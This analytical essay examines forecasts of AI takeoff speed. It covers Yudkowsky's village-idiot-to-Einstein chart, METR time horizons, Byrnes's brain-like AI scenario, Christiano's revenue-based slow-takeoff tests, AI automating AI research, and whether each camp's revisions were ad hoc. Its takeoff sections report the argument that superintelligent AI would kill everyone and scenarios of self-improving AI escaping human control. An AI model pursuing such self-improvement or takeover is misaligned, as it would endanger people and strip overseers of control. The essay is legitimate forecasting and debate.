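A time horizon also has no mark on it for the village idiot or for Einstein. The comparison is with a skilled programmer, and most people could not finish these tasks in any amount of time. One could still choose a range, say from tasks of one hour to tasks of one working year, or 2,000 hours, and ask how long AI needs to cross it:

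log2(2,000 / 1) ≈ 11 doublings

Eleven doublings take 2.7 years at 89 days each, 3.9 years at 131 and 5.9 years at 196, all far longer than a few weeks. All three estimates extrapolate far beyond the task lengths METR can measure, and they differ only in which past years' trend they extend.

### One crossing, six answers

Yudkowsky's critics mostly counted from GPT-3 or GPT-4, while he preferred to count from GPT-4o or o1. The table below gives the years from three possible starting dates to two possible end dates. The starting dates are when OpenAI presented GPT-3 (28 May 2020), GPT-4 (14 March 2023) and the preview of o1 (12 September 2024).

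| Start | To Olympiad gold, July 2025 | To near-complete Tier 4, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 5.1 years | 6.3 years |
| GPT-4 | 2.3 years | 3.5 years |
| o1 | 0.8 years | 2.0 years |

The longest answer is more than seven times the shortest, and all six use real models and real results.

Some starting points fit the evidence better than others, though. GPT-3 could not reliably multiply three-digit numbers, which most adults can do on paper, so it is too early a starting point for mathematics. GPT-4 passed professional exams and earned an A on Caplan's economics midterm, which the village idiot could not have done. Starting with o1 is more generous to Yudkowsky, but it is hard to reconcile with what he told Patel. If GPT-4 was already lingering in "a near human place" in 2023, AI can hardly have first reached the village idiot's level in late 2024, unless that place is below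 the village idiot.

The ends are debatable too. An Olympiad gold medallist is a very good teenager, and Einstein became famous for new theories rather than for solving problems with known answers. If the top of the range requires physical theories as good as his, or everything a physicist does in a working year, the crossing takes longer, by an unknown amount. Both ends are also mathematical, and mathematics is among the subjects in which AI has advanced fastest. The quickest defensible crossing is therefore about ten months in one subject, which is already longer than the weeks or hours in Yudkowsky's definition of FOOM. He can reasonably reply that FOOM was about an AI improving itself, whereas people did most of the work on these models.

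### Do people differ more than their brains?

The 2008 essay argued that Einstein and the village idiot must be close because they have the same brain parts and nearly the same genes. One critic in a related discussion now thinks this was never good evidence, and that he was "stupid" to accept it as late as 2022. Human performance simply varies a great deal. Chess ratings give an idea of how much. Under the Elo system a player who is D points weaker can expect to score

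1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game. The highest human rating on record in 2020 was Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and a beginner has about 800. The beginner can expect about one point from 160,000 games. Both players have a cerebellum.

AI has to cross the whole gap in ratings, which reflects training as well as talent. Among AI Impacts' volunteers, who had no special practice at sorting photographs, scores ranged from 74% to 89%. This is some evidence that similar brains perform similarly on an unfamiliar task and that years of practice make their performance diverge.

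Two older comments on LessWrong defend the view that the human range is small. One distinguishes quick, automatic abilities from slow, deliberate ones. It argues that Einstein and the village idiot are close together on most of what a brain does, because both learned a language without lessons, recognize objects and guess what other people want. They differ mainly in deliberate reasoning. The other comment argues that physicists get credit for results nobody else has found yet, so a small advantage in ability can lead to an enormous one in achievement. That would explain why Hofstadter felt that Einstein belonged far to the right on the scale of intelligence, even if the two men's brains differ little.

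Language models offer a rough parallel. One defender of the chart noted that Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 have much the same overall design and differ in "tweaks and special sauce", yet GPT-5 is much more capable. He predicted that if small design changes matter as much as the chart suggests, the chips, energy and code that trained the best models of 2025 should already be enough to train a superintelligence. Someone who extends METR's line would expect to need far more chips. Nobody has tested the prediction, but developers have trained models as good as GPT-4 with much less computation than GPT-4 took, which gives it some support.

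If the human range is wide, AI should cross it slowly whatever the method. Chess, draughts and Go fit this prediction, since their programs had little in common with language models and still took decades to cross the range. Image classification fits less well, as does one result in Go. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and, according to DeepMind, after three days of training won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. The field took thirty years to cross the range of human Go players, but one program did it in days once people knew how to build it.

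### Knowledge in place of intelligence

Another explanation, offered tentatively, is that the human range is small but AI has crossed it slowly because it has relied heavily on knowledge. On this view, performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, and a large amount of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Language models have read far more than any person, including a great many worked solutions, which hides how slowly they learn. But extra knowledge improves performance less than extra intelligence does, so their performance rises slowly.

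Suppose performance on the illustrative scale is intelligence plus the number of times the AI has doubled its knowledge:

P = I + log2(K)

An AI must know 2^5, or 32, times as much to gain the 5 points between the idiot and Einstein through knowledge alone. If it can double its knowledge each year, this takes five years. A design change that added 5 points to I would close the same gap at once, and the 2008 chart assumed this kind of change. On this account, the chart was right about brains but was no guide to the progress of machines that read the whole Internet.

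The best evidence for this view is that a person who plays a thousand games of chess or Go improves far more than a program does from the same thousand. A sceptic replied that researchers have had little reason to make programs learn from fewer games, because a program can easily play itself millions of times. Game-playing networks are also about a hundred times smaller than language models, which are perhaps ten to a hundred times smaller than the human brain, and larger networks need less data. These numbers are very rough, but they are enough to show that this weakness needn't be permanent.

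People sometimes explain the difference by pointing out that a child takes in an enormous amount by seeing and hearing. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, on Branwen's website, objects that sound and pictures hold less information than their size suggests, and that small models learn them easily. It adds that deaf or blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, which would be impossible if learning depended on that much input. The essay takes more seriously the explanation that children choose what to explore and can ask questions, while a model in pretraining reads whatever comes next.

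The same sceptic doubted that "intelligence" apart from knowledge is a useful idea, and thought the last few years of AI had steadily added small pieces of evidence against it. In experiments, human infants differ from chimpanzees more in copying others, even when the copied action is pointless, than in solving problems. Skills that people learn in one field carry over poorly to distant ones. Several Nobel laureates have promoted foolish theories outside their subjects. If the sceptic is right, there may be no separate quantity I for the models to lack, and claim D would be doubtful too. Another participant answered that children who copy may be playing with the actions to extract ideas from them, so copying could be a sign of general ability.

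Unlike most of this argument, the question of whether AI can learn from little experience can be tested. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. It resembles Cotra's test of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game in a few hours. The best model at the time scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard set-up. Astra scored 99.9% with extra software that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory. A large deficit in learning would explain the March score. It's hard to see how that deficit could have shrunk so much in six months if the models improved only by gaining knowledge, though they may also have learned general habits for playing such games.

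### Imitating people, then slowing down

Thane Ruthenis, a LessWrong writer, proposed that the chart failed because of how developers train language models. Pretraining on human text very quickly takes a model from knowing nothing to roughly the level of an ordinary person. Going further is difficult because the web has plenty of text by average people but little by brilliant ones, and reinforcement learning is a less efficient and less general substitute. On this view, AI has moved slowly through the human range because it learns by imitating people. He still expects an AI with the right underlying algorithm to behave much as the chart suggested.

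If this explanation is right, progress should have been fast while companies were scaling up pretraining, up to about GPT-4, and slower afterwards. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, replied that METR's time horizons show no such slowdown and, if anything, rise faster after GPT-4. Figures published since then support this, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days for the whole series. He also said that each time developers multiply their computation by the same factor and use it well, performance on the measures he considered relevant rises by roughly the same amount.

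Ruthenis answered that he had meant something else, the difference between progress within one training run and progress from one model to the next. In a run of a few months, a model goes from random output to roughly human ability, and people only have to keep the computers going. Every step after that takes new research by humans. FOOM, as he understands it, assumes a single method that would carry one system from nothing past the best humans. Another reader thought that the two men agreed about the rate of growth but disagreed about the period over which to judge it, and quoted Yudkowsky's remark that "Any process is continuous if you zoom in close enough."

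Ruthenis's version is harder to refute with a graph of successive models, because the graph combines all sources of progress, including new ideas, more chips and better data. His version can still be tested. AlphaGo Zero, an example of the kind of method he has in mind, surpassed the best human players in a single training run. A comparable test for language models would be one long run of reinforcement learning that took a model from ordinary competence to beyond the best specialists in many subjects, without its developers changing the method along the way. If progress keeps its pace but always needs another round of human research, Greenblatt is right about the speed, but Ruthenis may still be right about what causes it.

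### A range with no single crossing date

All of these explanations treat ability as one quantity, an idea that a participant in another LessWrong discussion said he no longer believed. He had expected AI to be worse than people at everything, then better at everything, but found it about as good as experts at one thing and useless at the next. If the trend continued, he joked, AI would be superhuman at group theory and only moderately good at ordering pizza.

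This jagged profile affects the arithmetic. Let s be the date on which AI passes the weakest humans at a task and e the date on which it passes the best. Then for a set of tasks the crossing lasts

T = (latest e) − (earliest s)

AI took 49 years to cross the human range in chess, about 30 in Go and 3 in image classification, an average of 27. But 60 years passed between the first time AI entered the range in any of these tasks, in 1957, and the last time it left, in 2017. Adding tasks can lengthen this period but never shorten it, so a critic of Yudkowsky can make it as long as they like by adding a task that AI does badly. His defenders can shorten it by counting only tasks that language models learned together.

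AI still falls short of people on many tasks. On the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, the best model trails ordinary people by more than a third. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes two trials in which Claude Opus 4.8 agents tackled questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. In September, OpenAI reported that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully.

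A participant in the same discussion agreed that ability is uneven but replied that this matters little on the scale of the chart. He expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years, in which case one line would describe the change well enough. He also thought lists of silly mistakes soon go out of date. One post had complained that models could not write a text of exactly the requested length, and a model released the next day did much better. If the gaps close within a few years of one another, the single scale will have been a fair simplification, but if AI develops new weaknesses as it loses old ones, there is no single date when it crosses the human range, and no forecast of one could have been correct.

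Another defense of the 2008 chart is that AI has hardly begun to cross the human range. A participant in the 2025 thread asked whether AI could yet work on its own as well as the worst members of various professions. He thought it probably could in therapy and tutoring, but not in many jobs that require long stretches of independent work. By that standard, AI is still below the chart's "village idiot" in much of working life, and the prediction of a short crossing has yet to be tested. But a system below that level has also won Olympiad gold and finished FrontierMath's hardest tier, a combination the chart cannot represent.

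## What both camps now say about takeoff

AI's slow progress through the human range has not settled the takeoff dispute, because the leading believers in a fast takeoff no longer base their case on that progress being quick. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks language models are the wrong kind of AI and expects a different kind to take off abruptly, however language models progress. Yudkowsky and Soares still expect thresholds, but they now argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone even if takeoff were slow. Christiano expected AI to attract enormous investment and revenue and disrupt the world before the most powerful systems arrived, and part of that prediction can be checked against figures from 2026.

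### Byrnes and the brain in a box

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) defended a scenario in which a small team with very little computation builds an AI that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. He thought most of his colleagues now laughed at this scenario. He didn't endorse every detail, but he found it far more plausible than the idea that language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence, which he guessed more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance believed.

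Byrnes's reason is a version of claim D. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The brain's design has to fit in the genome, yet it was enough for humans to invent farming, science and rockets. An ordinary person can learn to pilot a new remote-controlled robot in a few hours, without any further evolution. Byrnes expects an AI that runs on the right algorithm to learn new tasks in the same way.

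He put numbers on this, though most were guesses. Training such an AI to human level would take about one gaming graphics chip and a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. Once it had done anything impressive, people would need between 0 and 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence, and would get there within two years at most. By his account, *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others who expect language models to reach superintelligence, allows millions of person-years for the same progress.

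Byrnes thinks the gap is so small because the new AI could not become competent by imitation. Like Ruthenis, he thinks imitation takes language models to roughly human ability quickly and not much further. He compares his hypothetical AI to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing itself. Most of the work in training a program like that is getting it to the level of a skilled human, and a little more training takes it far beyond. Until then the new AI would look useless, because language models could already do everything it could, and do it better. So he expects that no company will deploy it before it becomes superintelligent, and that it will arrive in a world much like the present one.

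Byrnes disagrees with Yudkowsky about self-improvement. Yudkowsky stressed the effort in Bostrom's formula of effort divided by resistance, which grows once AI can do AI research. Byrnes thinks the resistance will be so low that human effort is enough. He expects the critical part to be over by the time an AI is good at AI research.

Byrnes expected Christiano to ask why nobody had already found such a valuable algorithm. He conceded that sudden breakthroughs are rare, and gave as examples wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. These examples don't help him much, because Christiano had always allowed for jumps in neglected fields, and few people were trying to improve suitcases. The brain is better evidence, because it proves that some algorithm learns the way people do. The size of the genome limits how long that algorithm can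 be, but this tells us little about how hard it is to find. Byrnes says that people have not found it despite decades of work and billions of dollars.

The objection that looks most damaging to me came from a commenter under *Foom & Doom 1*, who argued that developers can mix imitation with almost any other method of learning. Human brains imitate far less than language models do, but a brain-like algorithm would probably perform better if developers also trained it on an enormous amount of the best human data. The first versions would then be useful early, perhaps as improvements to existing products, and takeoff would be smoother.

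Whether a new kind of AI can be combined with today's chatbots depends partly on how different it is. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* arranges AI systems in a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017 and models that reason at length in 2024. If general AI branches off after the transformer, combining the two should be easy, and the companies with the most computers should keep their lead. Byrnes's scenario requires general AI to branch off much earlier.

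### What Byrnes has changed

In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, recorded for the podcast Doom Debates in early 2026, Byrnes said he now thinks "plateau" was the wrong word for what he expected of language models, because chess engines keep getting better at chess and nobody says they have plateaued. He now claims that language models will never match the brain along certain dimensions. When the host pressed him about coding agents, he said he had never held a strong view on how far they would get, but that if forced to guess, he would have expected them to be less powerful than they now are.

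He offered several tests of the remaining difference. He guessed that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, Anthropic's coding agent would be worse at using it than he was. He also expected a fast language model to do badly at controlling an oddly shaped robot body with a joystick, given a month to practise but no reinforcement learning. His most extreme example was millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years without new data. Humans in that position invented mathematics and an economy, but he doubted the models would build new knowledge on top of new knowledge in the same way.

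Anyone could run the programming-language test now at little cost. The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions, is already some evidence against his view, though he can reply that working out a small game is very different from developing a field over months.

His economic predictions are harder to test. He expects "catastrophe or utopia sooner than job loss", but when the host asked whether unemployment of 10 or 20% would mean that the new kind of AI had arrived, he would not commit to a figure. He said language models might take jobs that turn out to involve little invention. This is sensible, but it allows for language models to change the world before the new kind of AI arrives.

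### Yudkowsky and Soares on thresholds

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, along with online answers to many questions. In one of these, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they accept that AI progress can look incremental, citing METR's time horizons. They argue that a quantity can rise smoothly and still have abrupt effects, using Yudkowsky's old comparison to a nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had illustrated the point with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely.

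They answer the title question "Probably." They think it "decently likely" that an AI will improve itself to superintelligence at unprecedented speed, but they say their argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass us. They now treat a possible fast takeoff as a reason to act early. Their position is a significant retreat from the early 2010s, when, by Garfinkel's account, Yudkowsky's estimates of doom relied heavily on a fast takeoff.

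Yudkowsky's account of the chimpanzee comparison has also changed. In 2021 he resisted Christiano's suggestion that brain size explained most of the difference, and said that intelligence would be less dangerous by default if it did. He and Soares now write that, in gross anatomy, the main difference is that our brains are three or four times larger, with some changes to the wiring, and that this gradual growth still opened a huge gap. They also concede that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, since AIs had some knowledge of both from the start. Ngo made much the same point about cultural learning in 2021.

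Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that another three- or fourfold increase in size might be all an AI needs, or that it might need a new architecture and a decade of research. A note to the answer gives GPT-2 about 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-4, by an unofficial estimate, 1.8 trillion. That 1,200-fold increase equals between five and six successive increases of three and a half times, none of which set off a takeoff. Parameters are not neurons, so this does not refute the comparison with brains, but it does show that the comparison predicts little. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they don't know where the thresholds are, and that any of a dozen missing pieces could be the last one. Smooth progress before a takeoff therefore can't count as evidence against their view.

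Several reviewers thought the book skipped the years between now and superintelligence. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* says roughly the first two thirds of the book tell a story that people had already told on mailing lists and blogs, mostly between 2005 and 2008. Lawfare's review lists three questions the book leaves open, including what happens before the first superhuman AI.

*I enjoyed most of IABIED* gives the most careful version of this complaint. The reviewer, who used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, is sympathetic to the claim that a superintelligence built with today's methods, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. Concluding that everyone will die requires a further claim, either that the world will still look like today's or that the differences won't help. The reviewer once took Yudkowsky and Soares to mean the first. They now appear to rely on the second, which the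 book barely defends. The reviewer expects powerful AI to be available for some time before superintelligence, and expects researchers to learn from its misbehaviour. Takeoff speed therefore still matters to the argument, because it determines how much of this experience people will get.

### Revenue and investment

Christiano's side made forecasts that accountants can check. In 2023 a defender of slow takeoff suggested to Byrnes that they score the two views by AI's revenue. On the slow view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view, their revenue just before takeoff could be anything from $10 million to $10 trillion, a range of six tenfold steps. If each step is equally likely, the share of the fast view's probability that revenue R has already used up is

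s = log10(R / $10 million) / 6

and the evidence favours slow takeoff by a factor of 1 / (1 − s). At $1 billion, the defender's estimate for 2023, the factor was 1.5.

Revenue has grown a great deal since then. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Reuters, also citing a source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. If both reports are right, the combined revenue of about $135 billion gives s = 0.69 and a factor of about 3.2 in favor of slow takeoff, which would move someone who started at even odds to 76%.

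Byrnes rejected the scoring rule in 2023. He said fast takeoff doesn't predict what ordinary software earns, just as the law of conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium. He also thought everyone had known for decades that such software could earn at least $1 billion, since the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion. If the range starts at $1 billion, the factor today falls to 2.1.

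Byrnes's opponent answered that a theory of takeoff must address this, because if language models transform the world first, takeoff is slow whatever comes afterwards. Byrnes suggested that language models might become about as important as the internet and then stop. The opponent asked what principle would allow an impact of $1 trillion but rule out $10 trillion. That question has become harder for Byrnes to answer now that he has given up the word "plateau". Even if language models always remain weak at inventing new concepts, that does not obviously limit their revenue, since most paid work involves little invention.

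Investment also fits the picture Christiano described in 2021, in which developers compete with an industry that has invested trillions. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, after $410 billion the year before. The two years total more than $1.1 trillion, though not all of it is for AI. Christiano had argued even earlier that the 2008 debate was about a handful of people taking over the world, whereas the question was becoming whether a $10 trillion company could explosively grow to $300 trillion. Byrnes is one of the few who still defend the scenario of a small group taking over.

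Job disruption has lagged behind the money going into AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but their paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

### Why takeoff may not have begun

World output is not growing unusually fast. At the present rate of about 3% a year, it doubles in 23 years, while Christiano's slow takeoff requires a doubling in four. AI Impacts also quotes a companion forecast that output will double over eight years before it first doubles over two. An eight-year doubling requires growth of about 9% a year, which would appear sooner than a four-year doubling, but there is no sign of it either.

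In the 2025 discussion of the village idiot chart, Scholl concluded that takeoff, as Christiano defined it, had not started, so the years since GPT-3 were little evidence about whether it would be slow. Another participant thought takeoff had begun under conditions that nobody had modelled, since AI was already speeding up programming and mathematics without being fully general. Scholl replied that Christiano had predicted that "crazy stuff is already happening" before incredibly powerful AI arrives, so Christiano would have to call the takeoff fast if such an AI emerged from today's economy.

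Scholl is right about the definition. If output first doubles within a single year during 2031, the takeoff counts as slow only if output has finished a four-year doubling by the end of 2030. That doubling would have to begin by the end of 2026. Shorter timelines therefore make a fast takeoff more likely by this measure, even if AI itself improves no more abruptly. That may be part of why Christiano now reportedly gives slow takeoff only a 40% chance.

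The definition can also mislabel perfectly smooth growth. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into the part that AI drives and the rest. If AI's part accelerates steadily from a tiny base, total output hardly moves until AI is about to dominate it. Suppose the rest of the economy grows 3% a year and AI's output multiplies by g each year:

Y(t) = 1.03^t + a × g^t

Here a is AI's starting size relative to the rest of the economy. The table shows how much total output has grown over the previous four years when it is about to double within a single year for the first time.

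| AI's output multiplies each year by | Growth in total output over the previous four years | Christiano's label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 3.1-fold | Slow |
| 3 | 2.2-fold | Slow |
| 4 | 1.7-fold | Fast |
| 10 | 1.3-fold | Fast |

AI's output doesn't jump in any of these rows. The label changes from slow to fast at a growth factor of about 3.2, and OpenAI's annualized revenue grew by a factor of about 3.3, from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. The rapid growth that supports Christiano's account of the present would therefore lead to a fast takeoff by his definition if it lasted until AI's output rivalled everything else people produce. A slowdown before then would move the result back towards slow.

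The model also shows why world output can't yet resolve much of the debate about takeoff. The two companies' reported revenue is roughly a thousandth of world output. If AI's output tripled every year from that level, world growth would stay under 5% for about two years.

### AI that does AI research

Both camps expect AI to speed up AI research eventually, and this should be visible before world output changes. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Despite this rise, the company found no sustained twofold acceleration.

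These two results are compatible. If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time, research would speed up by a factor of 1.35. That is an overestimate, since this work still takes time and people still check it. A twofold speedup would need half of all the work to take no time. Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, also shows little acceleration. The best score rose about 15 points a year in the period after April 2024, and about 16 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

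This is consistent with a gradualist view. In the simple model that Christiano endorsed in 2021, AI overtakes people when the speedup reaches 2. Anthropic's result puts the industry before that point, and Christiano would expect the speedup to pass through 1.5 on the way there. But the approach has been fast, with Claude's share rising from under 1% to 26% in seven months.

*AI 2027* predicts a sharp takeoff by way of language models, and the AI Futures Project, which produced it, interprets the trend as pointing to one. In a 2026 update, the group reported that coding agents had progressed faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo, its best-known forecaster, had thought that an AI able to automate coding would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person three years. He shortened the task length to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed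 him.

What happens after AI takes over most of the research depends on the returns to research. Suppose AI does all the research, and every doubling of the total research done so far doubles AI's ability r times. Each doubling of research then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. With r = 1.5 each takes 0.71 times as long and growth explodes, while with r = 0.7 each takes 1.23 times as long and growth slows. Yudkowsky's "soft takeoff keyhole" is therefore wider than it sounds. At r = 1.05 each doubling is only about 3% shorter than the last, so growth can explode in theory and still look gradual for a long time. Nobody can estimate r from Anthropic's figures while people still lead most of the work and the supply of chips is also growing.

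Forecasts of when that stage will come rest on extrapolation. In September 2026 the magazine Exame reported on a paper by more than twenty researchers. Some of the paper's tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept such a date without changing their view, because an AI that builds smarter AIs is one of the feedback loops they expect to produce a threshold. Byrnes considers the whole trend irrelevant. He sees language models as research tools, like a programming library or a search engine, and doubts they will discover the next kind of AI by themselves.

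The best evidence for Christiano's view would be an economic boom while AI still needs people, for example world growth of 9% a year with several companies selling comparable systems. It would support Yudkowsky and Soares if one company's AI pulled far ahead of its rivals after a small change, with no matching increase in computation. The best evidence for Byrnes would be a system that a few people trained on a handful of chips, without a library of human text, and that learned something language models could not. A language model that worked alone for months on a subject it had invented, and kept getting better at it, would be evidence against his view.

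## Whether the revisions were principled or ad hoc

Yudkowsky, Byrnes, Christiano and several sceptics have each revised some of their claims about AI and kept the rest. That is reasonable in itself, since new evidence rarely bears on every claim a theory makes. But philosophers of science call revisions ad hoc when they change a theory just enough to escape each awkward fact, until nothing could count against it.

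### How to recognise an ad hoc revision

A revision can be principled and still be wrong. When Uranus strayed from the orbit Newton's laws predicted, Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where to look. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune about one degree from that spot. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet called Vulcan that nobody ever found, and Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for the oddity in 1915. Both times Le Verrier defended Newton's laws with an extra hypothesis that a telescope could check, which is why both revisions count as principled.

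Karl Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), accepted an added hypothesis only if it made the whole theory more testable. The Vulcan hypothesis meets this standard because it gave astronomers something new to look for. It would have failed if Le Verrier had added that no instrument could ever detect the planet.

Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that scientists may protect a "hard core" of claims by adjusting the assumptions around it, provided the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true. He called such a series of revisions progressive. If the adjustments only catch up with facts that other people discovered, the series is degenerating. He warned that a degenerating programme can recover, so any such verdict is provisional.

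Probability theory puts a price on a rescue. Suppose a theory T on its own rules out some observation E, and adding a hypothesis A makes E certain. Then

P(E | T) = P(A | T)

Suppose theory T predicts evidence E only if assumption A is true. If A was 10% likely before anyone needed it to explain E, then T gave E only a 10% chance, and observing E raises the odds of a rival theory that gave it a 50% chance by a factor of five relative to T. If there were already good reasons to put A at 40%, the rival's odds rise by a factor of only 1.25.

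A run of changes in one direction doesn't necessarily break the rule against predictable updates, which Yudkowsky invoked with Patel. Suppose someone thinks a crossing of the human range is equally likely to take one year or five, so their average estimate is three. After a year they will know which it is, and their estimate will rise to five or fall to one. Estimates of how long something will last tend to rise while it continues, and the chance of a sudden fall balances the rises.

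These ideas suggest five questions to ask about any revision:

1. **Did the person announce it in advance?** Someone who says beforehand what each result would do to their beliefs cannot pick the convenient reading later.
2. **Does the revised view exclude anything?** This is Popper's test.
3. **Does the added hypothesis have independent support?** If not, the rescue is expensive.
4. **Did the change carry through?** Conclusions that relied on the old claim should move with it.
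5. **Does the person hold opponents to the same standard?** People seldom notice that they have accepted an excuse from their own side that they would reject from the other.

For comparison, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* contains a revision that does well on the first four. Its writer had helped argue in advance that training a network purely to predict would produce a predictor, not an agent with its own goals, however large the network. This stayed true as models grew much larger, so the writer cut the probability that such training would produce an agent with its own goals from 5–10% to 1–5%. Between the midpoints of those ranges, the odds fall by a factor of about 2.6. The writer still thinks alignment is hard, and explains that this danger was never the main worry.

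Few of the revisions in the takeoff dispute are so tidy.

| Revision | Announced in advance? | Excludes anything? | Independent support? | Carried through? | Same standard for opponents? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky widens the human range | No | Barely | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Yudkowsky keeps the rest of his model | No | Little before takeoff | Partly | Disputed | No |
| Language models are not the kind of AI the theory was about | No | Yes in Byrnes's version, little otherwise | Partly | Yes in Byrnes's version | Partly |
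| The 2008 scale never concerned speed | Does not apply | No | Yes, in the essay itself | No | Yes |
| Christiano's update on Olympiad gold | Yes, with figures | Yes | Weak | Partly | Yes |
| Sceptics move the bar | Rarely | Only when they name a new test | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |

### Widening the range

Yudkowsky revised the human range to be "a little broader" in 2021, thought in 2023 that AI was "a bit more" likely to linger near human level, and agreed in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance. Three changes in the same direction are only weak evidence that the revisions were ad hoc, since someone whose estimates were equally likely to rise or fall would see three in a row go the same way one time in four. His stated reason, that he had neglected the stage when an AI has only some of its abilities, also didn't depend on saving his theory.

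He never put a number on "a bit more", which could mean a crossing of three years or of fifteen. If he had said in 2023 that he now expected four years, people could check in 2027 whether he had widened the range enough. Without a number, he can widen it again in 2030 without having been wrong in 2025. His concessions were honest about direction, and he made the last one more openly than most people in the dispute have conceded anything, but they didn't make his view any easier to test.

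He has a mixed record on the fifth question. He was right that his peers had made few clear bets against him. But in 2021 he asked Christiano for on-the-record proof that AlphaGo hadn't surprised Christiano, when his own expectations about the near future were no better documented than Christiano's.

### The wrong kind of AI

Byrnes and Ruthenis say that the old theory was about a different sort of machine. Their defense is legitimate in principle, because the behavior of one sort of machine doesn't refute a forecast about another. AI still hasn't reached the point at which Yudkowsky expected FOOM.

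However, those who make this move should still become less confident in the core of generality. How much less depends on how likely they thought it, before GPT-3, that a machine of the wrong kind would win Olympiad gold and write much of a company's code. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that such machines would probably top out below the village idiot, and Byrnes admits he would have guessed that coding agents would be weaker than they are. So both should be less confident than they were, though neither has said by how much.

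Byrnes is more willing than others to risk being proved wrong, because his version rules things out. He expects the new kind of AI to need about one gaming chip to reach human level, and his invented-language test for coding agents is easy to run. Saying only that language models aren't "real" general intelligence gives nobody anything to check. But Byrnes did worse by Popper's test when he gave up the word "plateau", because the claim that language models will stop improving is easier to refute than the claim that they will never match the brain along certain dimensions.

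### What the scale was about

Scholl read the village idiot and Einstein drawing as concerning only the space above humans. This is more a claim about what the essay says than a revision, and the essay supports it, since it never mentions calendar time. Scholl was also even-handed, holding Christiano to the exact wording of his definition of takeoff and the critics to the wording of the essay.

But a written claim circulated alongside the drawing. The comments on Barnett's 2023 post about human values, discussed below, include an older exchange in which someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, in the same sense that Einstein was only modestly smarter than George W. Bush. The writer doubted that going from understanding English to controlling Earth's destiny would "take that long", and Yudkowsky answered, "Well said."

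So at least one reader drew a conclusion about time from the small gap between two humans, and Yudkowsky approved. This is weaker evidence than it first looks, because the reader's comparison was with chess, where a few decades separated a program that made legal moves from one that beat grandmasters. As another commenter pointed out, a superintelligence within a few decades would still fit that comparison. The exchange shows that people used the scale to predict speed, but not that they agreed the crossing would take weeks. Scholl's reading therefore defends the essay but not the expectation of a fast crossing, which Yudkowsky has partly given up.

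### Christiano's promise and the sceptics' bars

Christiano is the only one of the main disputants who said in advance which result would change his mind and by how much. That commitment is very valuable because it kept him from explaining the Olympiad result away, but it doesn't show that the result was good evidence for changing his view. Christiano never fully explained why a mathematics medal should make a sudden takeoff more likely, and nobody can tell whether the medal contributed to his later, larger shift.

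Sceptics of AI have often done the reverse, replacing a test once a machine passed it. There is a decent case for this, because people choose a test believing that only an intelligent system could pass it, and a program that passes by some unforeseen route may show that they were wrong about the test. People learned something about chess as well as computers from Deep Blue, for example. But if every test turns out not to have measured intelligence, then sceptics were wrong about what each machine would be able to do, and they should expect to be wrong about the next machine.

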